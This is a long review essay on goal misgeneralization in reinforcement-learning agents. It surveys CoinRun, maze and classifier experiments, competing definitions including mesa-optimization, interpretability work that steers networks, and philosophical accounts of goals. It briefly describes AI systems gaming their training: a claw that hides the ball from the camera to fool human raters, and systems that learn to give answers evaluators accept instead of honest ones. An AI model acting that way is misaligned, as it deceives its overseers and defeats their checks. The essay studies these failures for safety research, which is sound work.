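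In an appendix, Shah and colleagues extend the idea to image classifiers, including one from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin. To find out whether people would notice a bad classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained one to tell wolves from huskies using 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. Shah and colleagues suggest that one can interpret it as having the misgeneralized goal of detecting snow. They offer similar interpretations of classifiers that detected rulers instead of tumours, the hospital instead of pneumonia, and smiles instead of criminality (a project they do not endorse).

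The snow classifier clearly meets the second and third conditions, since it is bad at finding wolves and good at finding snow. The first condition is more doubtful. Training such a small classifier from scratch on 20 pictures is already quick, so saying that tuning would be quicker means little.

If the snow classifier qualifies, so does almost any shortcut that a model applies reliably. The definition still excludes failures in which the model does nothing else well, such as the small robot model that usually reached for neither bowl. But it doesn't separate shortcuts that a model pursues from those it merely applies, because detecting snow accurately is enough to qualify.

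### Goals inside the network

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses a stricter standard, based on how the model chooses what to do. It describes a policy as planning towards internally represented goals if the policy consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Its clearest example is PlaNet, an agent with separate learned models for the current state, the results of each action, and reward. PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and estimates the reward. An outcome counts as PlaNet's goal if the reward model has learned a robust representation of it.

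If an agent built like this gets better at predicting the results of its actions, it should have fewer capability failures. But if its reward model is biased, better predictions can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong outcome.

The agents in CoinRun and the mazes have no separate planning component. A single network could still learn to plan implicitly, and Ngo and colleagues cite studies of networks that appeared to do so, including some that planned routes through unfamiliar places. They considered how far ordinary policies do this an important open question.

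Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, are stricter still. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Training is itself a search of this kind, through possible settings of the weights. When training produces a network that runs its own search, they call the network a mesa-optimizer, and they call the objective used in that search its mesa-objective.

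We can't tell from a system's behaviour alone whether it is an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle but does not search for ways to do so. They add that image classifiers are not, in general, optimizers either.

Hubinger and colleagues also anticipated the colour experiments with a hypothetical maze agent that earns reward for reaching doors, all of which are red in training. Given blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it might head for the red objects. They would say the agent had a misaligned mesa-objective only if it was searching for ways to reach red things. They acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent pursuit of an unsafe objective, which is their ultimate concern.

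Mesa-optimization and goal misgeneralization overlap but are not the same. Shah and colleagues treat a misaligned mesa-optimizer as one type of goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralization can occur without learned search, and that their own experiments do not show learned search.

### Causal confusion

Some researchers regard goal misgeneralization as a direct result of causal confusion, in which a learner mistakes a feature that accompanies the cause of an outcome for the cause. De Haan and colleagues used "causal confusion" to describe the driving network that braked because the brake light was on. According to the researchers who hold this view, an agent acquires the wrong goal when the accompanying feature is easier to learn than the real cause. CoinRun fits this account well because the coin causes the reward and the wall only accompanies it.

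The keys-and-chests agents fit less well. Their keys helped cause the reward until there were more keys than chests. Shah and colleagues describe another agent that overvalued something useful for earning reward. In their grid world, apples earn reward and monsters cause penalties. Shields protect against monsters, so collecting them helped the agent during training, when episodes lasted 25 steps. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples as a result.

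Many of these policies arise from causal confusion, but the concept is not a suitable definition of goal misgeneralization. It excludes some cases of goal misgeneralization and includes failures that nobody would describe as pursuing a goal, such as that of the brake-light network.

### When the reward is wrong

All of these accounts assume that the training reward was right. If it does not match what the designer wants, the problem is reward misspecification, which makes specification gaming possible. Ngo and colleagues describe a simulated claw trained to grab a ball using feedback from people who watched it through a camera. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping.

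Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two problems by how well the behaviour scores on the training reward. The claw scored well, but the CoinRun agent scores badly when it runs past the coin.

Shah and colleagues make the same distinction with three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind, the design objective is what they use in training, and the revealed objective is what best describes the system's behaviour. A gap between the first two is misspecification, also called outer misalignment, and a gap between the last two is goal misgeneralization, or inner misalignment. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the term inner alignment for systems that run a learned search. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system can have both gaps at once.

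With human feedback, it can be hard to know which gap is responsible. InstructGPT, a language model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to be informative from innocuous questions and carried this over to harmful ones, which would be goal misgeneralization. But its raters had been told to put helpfulness first, and if they would have preferred the harmful answer, the problem was in the feedback.

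Correct feedback would not remove the ambiguity. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee a system that reports its beliefs honestly, even if the feedback is always correct. Training might instead produce a system that gives the answers its evaluators would accept. The two systems receive the same feedback until the evaluators can be wrong, just as "go right" and "go to the coin" earn the same reward until the coin moves.

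### Four cases compared

The table applies the four definitions to the same four cases. The last two columns show whether the system has a goal in the stricter sense, since Ngo and colleagues describe goal misgeneralization itself in terms of behaviour.

| Case | Langosco and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | Ngo and colleagues: internal goal | Hubinger and colleagues: learned search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
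| CoinRun agent runs past the coin | Yes informally; the formula could go either way | Yes, if quick tuning would make it seek the coin | Unknown | Unknown |
| Maze agent goes to the yellow gem | Yes, if the designer wanted lines | Yes, if the designer wanted lines and the agent could see them | Unknown | Unknown |
| Pong agent follows a "lazy" opponent | Close to a tie | Unclear | No for the decision tree; unknown for deep networks | No for the decision tree; unknown for deep networks |
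| Classifier detects snow instead of wolves | A tie, and outside the intended setting | Yes | No | No |

The behavioural definitions apply most easily to the yellow gem. The gem is somewhere new in each maze, so no simple reaction to the square ahead would reach it, while "go to the yellow object" predicts the whole route. Under the first condition in Shah and colleagues' definition, though, episodes where shrinking the image had erased the line would be capability failures, because no amount of tuning could have made the agent see it.

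Pong raises the same problem as the thermostat. "Move up when the opponent is higher" and "stay level with the opponent" are about equally simple and predict the same moves, so whether the system counts as an agent or a device depends on the choice of prior. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on how closely the agent matches the lazy opponent and how quickly it could learn to watch the ball. The stricter definitions clearly exclude the readable version of the agent, because a decision tree that compares two heights does not predict outcomes or search through plans.

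In Pong, an agent that relies on the wrong object also loses the game. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) argues that outside the laboratory, pursuing the wrong goal may often also lead to a failure of capability. Goal misgeneralization is then hard to tell apart from capability failure, even though the definitions separate them.

The disagreement over the snow classifier is about what the word "goal" should cover. The classifier's answers don't affect which picture comes next, so it has nothing to plan. Describing it as a device that follows the rule "say wolf when there is snow" predicts the same answers as describing it as an agent that tries to "earn a point for each snowy picture labelled wolf", so comparing the two descriptions can't show which fits better. Shah and colleagues require only that there is a task the classifier does well. The stricter definitions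 exclude it because Ribeiro and colleagues used a logistic regression, which simply adds up weighted features of the picture.

CoinRun falls between the gem and Pong. The agent gets past varied obstacles on its way to the same place, but a fairly simple rule might describe how it does so. No experiment has shown whether the agent's network predicts where its actions will lead.

### Weak points

The agents-and-devices method depends heavily on its priors. If the devices include every possible computer program, some will contain a planner and behave exactly like agents. Orseau and colleagues note that describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of that planner to the description, however much behaviour the observer sees. One remedy is to penalize programs that take a long time to run. But this penalizes devices for planning and not agents, so everything may start to look like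 an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest lowering the prior probability of goals. An observer can therefore shift the classification towards agent or device by adjusting the assumptions.

The calculation is also impractical for most real tasks, as Langosco and colleagues acknowledge, because it requires knowing how an agent would behave under every candidate reward function. This is manageable for a few hundred squares in a grid. For a game like CoinRun, they mention training an agent on each candidate as one option. At about 30 hours of GPU time per agent, a thousand candidates would take more than three years on one GPU.

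"Low" test reward has no fixed meaning either. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that Langosco and colleagues formally define goal-directedness but not low reward, and that Shah and colleagues specify no reference value. The CoinRun agent that picked up misplaced coins by accident did poorly compared with an agent that seeks coins, but slightly better than one that moves randomly and much better than one that stands still.

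Shah and colleagues' third condition also needs a restriction, because every behaviour fits some goal. A bottle cap, for example, is consistent with the goal of behaving like a bottle cap. When choosing their examples, Shah and colleagues therefore looked for a "non-trivial" task on which the model gets a near-optimal score, but they left it to judgment which tasks are trivial.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by naming a suspected proxy in advance and measuring it, though this works only for a proxy that someone has already thought of. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, for example, scored their maze agents on reaching the corner, a score they never used in training. This was harder with keys and chests, where no simple proxy was available, so they counted the keys an agent was carrying. Because at most three chests were within reach in the relevant levels, carrying more than three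 keys suggested that the agent put too much weight on collecting keys.

"Quick tuning" is the vaguest term in any of the definitions. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional and the question of what tuning can achieve "thorny". They illustrate the account with a flight-booking assistant that has only three adjustable numbers, for cost, stops and night flights. Changing those numbers could make it choose the most expensive flight, so it is capable of that, but not of choosing the flight with the least daytime travel, which would require a new feature.

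A neural network with millions of weights has no such obvious boundary. Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents for 200 million steps. If one of those agents learned to collect misplaced coins after another 2 million, that would be quick compared with starting over, but it would not show whether the agent could already recognize coins or had just learned to.

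## Whether the agent fails to see the target or fails to pursue it

An agent that runs past a coin may have failed to detect it, mistaken something else (such as the end wall) for the thing that earns reward, or detected the coin and gone elsewhere anyway. The run to the end of the level looks the same in all three cases, but the agent is plainly pursuing something other than the coin only in the third.

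Langosco and colleagues leave open whether the agent fails to see the target or fails to pursue it. In their introductory example, an agent "might not recognize the coin" in an unfamiliar place and so navigates competently to the wrong place, which they count as goal misgeneralization. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, this could be a capability failure, because teaching a network to see coins may take much more tuning than teaching it to act on a coin signal it already has.

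An agent's behaviour gives only weak clues about whether it fails to see the target or fails to pursue it. An agent that touches visible coins more often than invisible ones must register the visible ones somehow, but the two teams that made this comparison got different results. Other researchers have examined the networks' internals.

### A mouse that usually took the cheese

The most thorough examination is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). It studied a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese at random places in the top-right 5-by-5 region. The agent's network has about 3.5 million weights and receives an image of the whole maze at every step, so the cheese is always in the image.

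Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the training region and off the route to the corner. Each of these mazes has a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. Chance contact explains much less here than in CoinRun, because the agent had to leave the route to the corner to get the cheese.

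Three distances helped predict which way the agent would go: the straight line from the cheese to the corner, the straight line from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. The agent was less likely to take the cheese when any of these was larger. Together they predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Leaving out the distance from the cheese to the corner lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point.

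This partly fits the rule "go to the upper right, then look for cheese nearby". But that rule is too narrow, because the agent also left its route to go toward cheese well outside the region where it had always found cheese.

An efficient mouse would ignore the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, since it can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues take the effect of this distance as a sign that cheese attracts the agent when it is visually close. This result is the least secure of the three, because when they repeated the analysis on 13 networks trained with regions of different sizes, the effect was zero or reversed in four of them.

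Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on the context. The same statistics could also arise if the network had only one goal, cheese, but was bad at detecting it far from its usual place. The network would then go to the corner by default when it missed the cheese.

### Swapping what the network registers

A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of grids called channels. Each number in a grid, called an activation, describes roughly the corresponding part of the image. About halfway through, the maze network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels and found 11 with high activations where the cheese was. When they moved the cheese, the high activations moved too.

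To test whether these channels affect behaviour, they ran the network on one maze while replacing the values of the 11 channels with those computed from another maze. If the channels matter only because they locate the cheese, the swap should change little when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and should make the agent act as if the cheese had moved when it is in a different place. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

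The 11% shows that the channels also carry some other information. The contrast was smaller in a second measure, the average change in action probabilities over all the squares of 30 mazes. The probabilities changed by 1.26% when the other maze's cheese could be anywhere and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. Swapping 11 random channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. Mini and colleagues call these results somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels depended only on the cheese's position.

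The agent's response also depended on where the swapped-in cheese was. If it was near the corner, the agent went to it. If it was far away, for instance at the bottom right, the agent usually ignored it and went to the top right, much as it often ignores real cheese in such places.

### Redirecting the mouse

Mini and colleagues then wrote a false cheese signal into the network by setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. But they could not steer it to every location, and steering was hardest for places far from the route to the corner.

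They measured this control in mazes without cheese. For a target square $t$ steps away, the score is

$$\left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

where $\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the probability of taking the correct step from each square along the route. The score is therefore a typical probability per step, not a success rate. If a square 20 steps away has a score of 0.695, the mouse has less than one chance in a thousand (0.695²⁰) of walking there without a single pause or wrong turn. In mazes 13 squares across, the score averaged 0.647 with the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they did not find.

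These edits help separate poor detection from weak pursuit. If the agent ignored distant cheese only because its internal signal was faint, a strong artificial signal should have fixed the problem, but the agent still went to the corner in many cases. This result is not conclusive, because the edits did not change the undiscovered tracking mechanisms, which would still have indicated that there was no cheese.

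A second method changes the whole layer at once. Mini and colleagues recorded the activations at the start of a maze with the cheese present, recorded them again without it, and called the difference the cheese vector. While the agent moved through the maze, they changed its activations $a$ to

$$a' = a + \alpha\,(a_{\text{cheese}} - a_{\text{no cheese}})$$

Subtracting the vector ($\alpha = -1$) made the agent much less likely to turn toward the cheese. This has to happen on the starting square, because there $a$ equals $a_{\text{cheese}}$ and the subtraction leaves exactly the activations of a maze without cheese. The more informative result is that the same vector kept working after the agent had moved, and even in other mazes if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. In most of the examples, subtracting the vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese.

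Adding the vector ($\alpha = +1$) did not make the agent more likely to go to the cheese, so the vector seems to encode the presence of cheese at a certain place rather than how strongly the agent is drawn to it. The experiment also shows why behaviour is a poor guide to whether the agent fails to see the cheese or fails to pursue it, since the mouse heads for the corner in both cases.

They made a top-right vector similarly, by comparing a maze with a copy whose path extended further into the corner. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make that less likely. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. Each vector controls the agent in only one direction, and Mini and colleagues cannot fully explain why.

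### What a CoinRun network detects

The best internal evidence about the coin comes from an agent that played ordinary levels. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, trained a CoinRun agent with PPO for about 2 billion steps, until it failed only about one level in 200. They grouped the channels in the third of its five convolutional layers into features and looked at the image patches that each feature responded to most. Some features responded to buzzsaws, enemies or the ends of platforms. One responded to coins, and another to long walls facing left, like the one at the end of a level.

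A network with separate features for coins and walls is not simply confusing the two, but it still makes mistakes. In one frame, it misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, as a coin. The critic's estimate of the chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single step, too briefly to affect the agent's behaviour. Since every coin in training was near a wall, the coin feature may depend partly on the wall, in which case it would respond less to a coin in the open.

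Hilton and colleagues also mention that coins never appeared in the left half of the agent's view during training, because the agent is always at the centre of the screen and the coin was always to its right. This may explain the agent that kept jumping against the end wall with a coin in full view behind it. The convolutional layers apply the same detectors everywhere, so they might well respond to a coin on the left. But the later layers have separate weights for each part of the image, and the weights for the left half were never trained on a coin there. The agent could therefore be blind to coins behind it even though its early layers detect them. This is an inference from the network's design, and it would not explain why an agent runs past a coin that approaches from the right.

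To show that the agent relied on the features they had found, Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights to remove one feature at a time and tested each edited network on 10,000 levels. Without the buzzsaw feature, the share of levels the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other failures hardly changed. The edited agent was not completely blind to buzzsaws, since the original agent lost 32.20% of levels to them when they were made invisible. Hilton and colleagues also removed the feature for enemies moving left, but not the coin feature. Removing the coin feature and testing the agent on levels with moved coins would show whether the coin influences where the agent goes.

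### Why a highlighted coin proves little

Hilton et al. and Langosco et al. both made saliency maps for the critic. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that 11 papers used saliency maps to support 46 claims about agents' behaviour. Only three of the claims came with more direct experimental evidence.

They tested claims of this kind by changing the state of the game. In Breakout, agents are widely said to aim the ball through a gap in the bricks, and a saliency map of their agent highlighted the gap. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the strength of the highlighting changed with the gap's position, and when they mirrored the scene, the highlighting did not reliably carry over. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. Showing random scores or repeatedly resetting the score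 made the agent play worse, while holding it fixed did much less harm, yet the maps looked about the same in every case.

One problem is that most saliency methods blur, mask or recolour pixels, which produces images the game would never show. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing them by experiment.

CoinRun poses another problem because the coin and the long wall always appear together in training. In an example from Hilton and colleagues, the critic's estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both versions would be equally accurate in training, but a map would make the coin look much more important in the second. A coin in the middle of a level would raise the estimate by 1 point in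 the first network and by 3 in the second. Langosco and colleagues' comparison of images with and without a coin is better evidence than any of the maps, but it tested only the critic, not the actor.

Probes are small classifiers that researchers train to read one fact from a network's activations. A probe's success doesn't establish that the network uses that fact, because a network can encode a cue without acting on it. The same limitation appeared with the robot models. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024), probes could tell with about 99% accuracy whether there was cheese on a particular square of a maze. They did almost as well on the first layer, which has barely processed the image. A probe can succeed there simply because the cheese is visible in the picture.

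### Plans inside Sokoban networks

More recent work combines probes with interventions, and some has found whole plans. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A careless push can make a level unsolvable, so looking ahead is useful. The agent's network has a memory and processes each observation three times before the agent moves, but it has no built-in planner or model of the game.

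The researchers trained probes to predict, for every square, whether and from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and whether and in which direction a box would next leave it. Probes that used the network's activations did far better than probes that used only the picture of the board. The predicted moves usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When they made the agent wait five steps before moving, these paths became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was still computing its plan.

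Bush and colleagues then changed the agent's plans by adding the probes' directions to its activations. In levels with a short and a long route, they marked the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer they changed, compared with about 30% for random changes of similar size. Making it push a box along the long route was harder, with success rates between 56% and 81%.

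*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism in a similar network. Particular channels store the direction in which the agent will push a box from each square. The network's weights extend these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases its last few steps, which leaves room for another route.

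*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies a small game in which the agent must learn from feedback which shape belongs in which bucket. The paper breaks the network's activations into many features, few of which are active at once, and finds some that correlate with the hidden rule or a particular action under it. This correlation is weaker evidence than changing an agent's plan and seeing the agent carry out the new one.

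None of these agents had learned to follow a spurious cue, but the same methods could help researchers study agents that have. Mini and colleagues found channels in the maze network that represent the cheese's location, but they did not find a planned route. If researchers could decode a planned route to the corner from the network before the mouse moved, while the cheese channels marked the cheese somewhere else, they would have direct evidence that the agent registers the cheese but goes elsewhere. The maze and CoinRun agents may not plan at all, since their tasks may not require it. However, Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a residual network, the general type of network that Langosco and colleagues used.

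### The cheese, the coin and the yellow gem

The cheese maze is the clearest case in which an agent registers the target but sometimes goes elsewhere. The network trained with cheese in the 5-by-5 region tracks the cheese around the maze and uses its location to choose a route, but still often prefers the corner when the cheese is far from it. This conclusion applies to a network that had found cheese on many different squares. Agents trained with the cheese always in the corner, or in a 2-by-2 region, did not pursue it at all outside the 5-by-5 region, and Mini and colleagues left them out of their comparison of networks. Those agents never needed to tell cheese apart from the corner, so they may have no cheese-tracking channels. Repeating the channel swaps on them would be a good next experiment because they fail more completely.

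The evidence about the coin is weaker, but it also suggests that the agent sees coins ahead of it and fails to pursue them. A CoinRun network can have a feature that detects coins, and an agent could do well in training without using that feature to steer. The agent is more likely to overlook coins behind it. There is little evidence that it mistakes the wall for a coin, although the wall may help it recognize one.

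An experiment by Armstrong and colleagues suggests that if the agent does lack an ability, it can acquire it quickly. They took an agent trained with the coin at the wall and trained it for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using an estimated reward that favoured the coin. The standard agent's whole training took 200 million steps. The retrained agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent, and it turned back for a coin behind it where the standard agent had stayed at the wall. The comparison isn't exact, because the retrained agent saw two frames at a time instead of one, and 71.70% is far from mastery. But the speed of the improvement counts against calling the original behaviour a capability failure, even if the agent had not been detecting coins before.

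In the yellow gem case, the agent probably fails to see the red line and mistakes the gem for its target. The line often vanished when the game shrank the image. Even when it survived, an agent that relied on the green colour channel would hardly see it, and the gem would look much like the object that had always earned reward.

The orderly preferences that Brown and Young found do not rule out this kind of blindness, because an object that an agent cannot see would also get a consistently low score. Putting a single black object in a maze with pale walls would help show whether their agents avoided black or failed to notice it against the black walls.

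## Whether acting to reach a cue makes it a goal

If the maze mouse registers the cheese and walks to the corner anyway, it is natural to say that the corner is its goal. The argument for saying so has three premises:

1. The policy's actions bring the agent to the cue.
2. They do so from new starting points and around new obstacles.
3. Whatever organizes behaviour in this way is a goal.

If all three are true, the cue is a goal. Experiments can show whether an agent reaches the cue and how flexibly it does so. The maze agent finds the corner in mazes it has never seen, which is evidence of flexibility. The CoinRun agent gets past new obstacles, but it starts at the far left of every level, so the experiments don't show what it would do from anywhere else.

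The third premise is about what "goal" means, and most objections to the argument target it. Langosco and colleagues in effect accept this premise, since they use "goal" for any behaviour that optimizes something, whether or not it involves reaching a particular place.

### Thermostats and light-seekers

One objection is that the argument also applies to very simple machines. One example is a cart with two light sensors and two driven wheels, in which each sensor speeds up the wheel on the opposite side. The cart turns toward a lamp and rolls up to it from anywhere in the room. A thermostat keeps a room near its set temperature in all kinds of weather. If these machines have goals, we learn very little from saying that the CoinRun agent has one.

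Daniel Dennett, the philosopher whose ideas underlie the comparison of agents and devices, accepts part of this consequence. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the thing's material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what it was built to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and desire given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably and extensively predictable from the intentional stance. He holds that we can choose whether to adopt the stance, but that whether its predictions succeed is an objective fact.

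Dennett's test case is a lectern, which we could describe as longing to stay at the centre of the civilized world. This correctly predicts that it will stay put, but we knew that already, so the description adds nothing. A thermostat is a slightly better candidate for beliefs and desires, but the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about it concerns heat. If we gave it more abilities, such as seeing people shiver, inferring from its location that the winter will be cold, and buying its own fuel, it would suit fewer and fewer other jobs, and it would make more sense to say that it has beliefs about the temperature of the room.

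*Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), a response to an earlier version of the essay, compares calling a thermostat intentional to counting 1 or 2 as numbers. The simplest cases are uninteresting by themselves, but a theory that left them out would be arbitrary.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a "unity condition" that would exclude the simplest machines. It lets us explain behaviour by wants and thoughts only if this brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. If an animal waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical, that one link between stimulus and movement is enough to explain the behaviour. But suppose it runs, swims or climbs in response to various smells and sounds, and these episodes have in common only that each tends to bring it food. We then need the idea of getting food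 to describe them, even though each episode may have a complete mechanical explanation.

The cart fails this condition, because "turn toward the brighter side" describes everything it does. The CoinRun agent comes close to failing too, since "go right, and jump when something is in the way" covers most of its behaviour. The maze agent satisfies the condition to a modest degree. It may need to go up, down, left or right, depending on the layout of the whole maze, and its moves have in common that they lead to the corner. But it has few ways of acting compared with Bennett's animal, and only one kind of evidence. The thermostat objection therefore calls for a stricter reading of "organizes" in the third premise, which the maze agent meets better than the CoinRun agent does.

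### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They ask how much better we can predict a policy's actions by assuming that it optimizes some utility function $U$, which assigns a value to each outcome, than by guessing at random. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

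Here $\pi$ is the policy under study, each $D$ is one of its decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available for that decision, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of possible actions. The set $\Pi_U$ contains the model policies used for prediction. For each level of success at $U$, it includes the policy that reaches that level while otherwise acting as randomly as possible, so an agent can count as goal-directed without being perfect. The formula uses the model policy that predicts best.

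In tasks with multiple steps, a model policy chooses an action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is roughly the utility expected after that action and $\beta$ represents the agent's rationality. At $\beta = 0$ the model acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the best action more reliably.

MacDermott and colleagues describe a mouse that has cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80% of the time. The best model policy also moves toward the cheese with probability 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves under this policy is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50, compared with ln 0.5, or about −0.69, under random guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms). A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

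For longer tasks, the maximum score is the sum of the logarithms of the number of actions at each decision. Multiplying the utility function by a constant does not change the score. A policy scores zero for any outcome it cannot influence, so the measure does not attribute to a weather forecaster the goal of making it rain.

### A habit of moving right

Another objection is that "always move right" is a habit and needs no destination. A high MEG score does not rule this out. For example, an agent in an empty corridor could have exactly ten moves, each of which can be up, down, left or right. It moves right every time and reaches the far end, ten squares away.

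Guessing at random gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the agent is trying to reach the end, each move has a probability of 1, because one wrong move would leave it short. Over ten moves, this improves the log-probability by 10 × ln 4, or about 13.9 nats, so the path is about a million times as probable under the goal as under random guessing. But the habit "always move right" also gives each move a probability of 1, so it improves the log-probability by the same amount.

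If the corridor is blocked just to the right of the agent, the only remaining route to the same end runs two squares left, one up, twelve right and one down, and the agent has exactly 16 moves. If it takes this route, the goal again predicts every move and gains 16 × ln 4, or 22.2 nats. An agent with a strict habit of moving right would never leave the starting square. A looser habit of moving right three-quarters of the time and otherwise picking one of the other three directions fits the path as well as any habit of this kind can.

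| Path | Moves | Gain from the goal "reach the right-hand end" | Gain from the habit "move right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 10 | 13.9 nats | 13.9 nats |
| Detour that starts to the left | 16 | 22.2 nats | 8.8 nats |

The difference on the detour is 13.4 nats, so the path is about 650,000 times as probable under the goal as under the loose habit. The four moves in other directions account for about three-quarters of this difference, though they are only a quarter of the path.

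Even the detour doesn't rule out every habit. If the passage has no junctions, an agent that simply keeps following it will make the same 16 moves as one that has the goal of reaching the end. Telling the two apart requires junctions where the correct turn depends on where the end is.

Mazes are full of such junctions, and each wrong turn leads to a dead end. A mouse could get through by keeping to one wall, but it would explore many dead ends, and a network without memory could not easily track which way it was going. A short list of directions therefore poorly describes an agent that goes fairly directly to the corner in maze after maze.

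Ordinary CoinRun levels lack this kind of evidence because the agent hardly ever needs to go left. With 15 actions to choose from, a 35-step run could score up to about 95 nats (35 × ln 15), but most of that score could come from a habit of moving right. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent walk through the end wall, it kept going right every time, which also fits a habit.

A better test would be a CoinRun level where the way right is a dead end and the agent has to go back left to climb over it. If the agent turned back, that would be strong evidence that it was trying to get further right. If it kept jumping at the dead end, the result would be harder to interpret, because the agent might have the goal but lack the skill for a kind of level it had never seen.

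### Many goals for one behaviour

Even if a goal explains an agent's behaviour better than a habit does, several goals may fit that behaviour. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives might explain what their agents did, and consider it enough for their purposes to have found one plausible proxy.

Armstrong and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization is similarly permissive. It requires that the agent maximize some reward function in both the training and test environments, and that doing so look like maximizing the intended reward only in training. Their reward functions can depend on the agent's actions as well as its situation. We could therefore write one that rewards exactly the moves a policy makes, so a policy of "always press right" would maximize some reward function.

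MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions. They avoid this trivial result by measuring goal-directedness toward other things, such as the agent's position. The score then depends on which things the researcher chooses, so a policy can look aimless if it pursues something that nobody thought to measure.

The measure also cannot separate the coin from the wall on ordinary levels. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect an outcome $T$ only through $S$, the agent scores at least as high for $S$ as for $T$ when any utility function over each is allowed. In CoinRun training, the agent can get the coin only by reaching the end of the level. Even a perfect coin-seeker would therefore score at least as high for reaching the end as for getting the coin.

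Behaviour can also suggest a narrower goal than the one the agent was trained for. MacDermott and colleagues tested optimal policies in a small grid world with a cliff and widened the goal from one square to four along each of two edges. Scores for the true goal fell as it became easier to reach, because success was weaker evidence of deliberate optimization. But when they searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high. The policies always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that assigned value only to those squares predicted their moves better than the true goal did.

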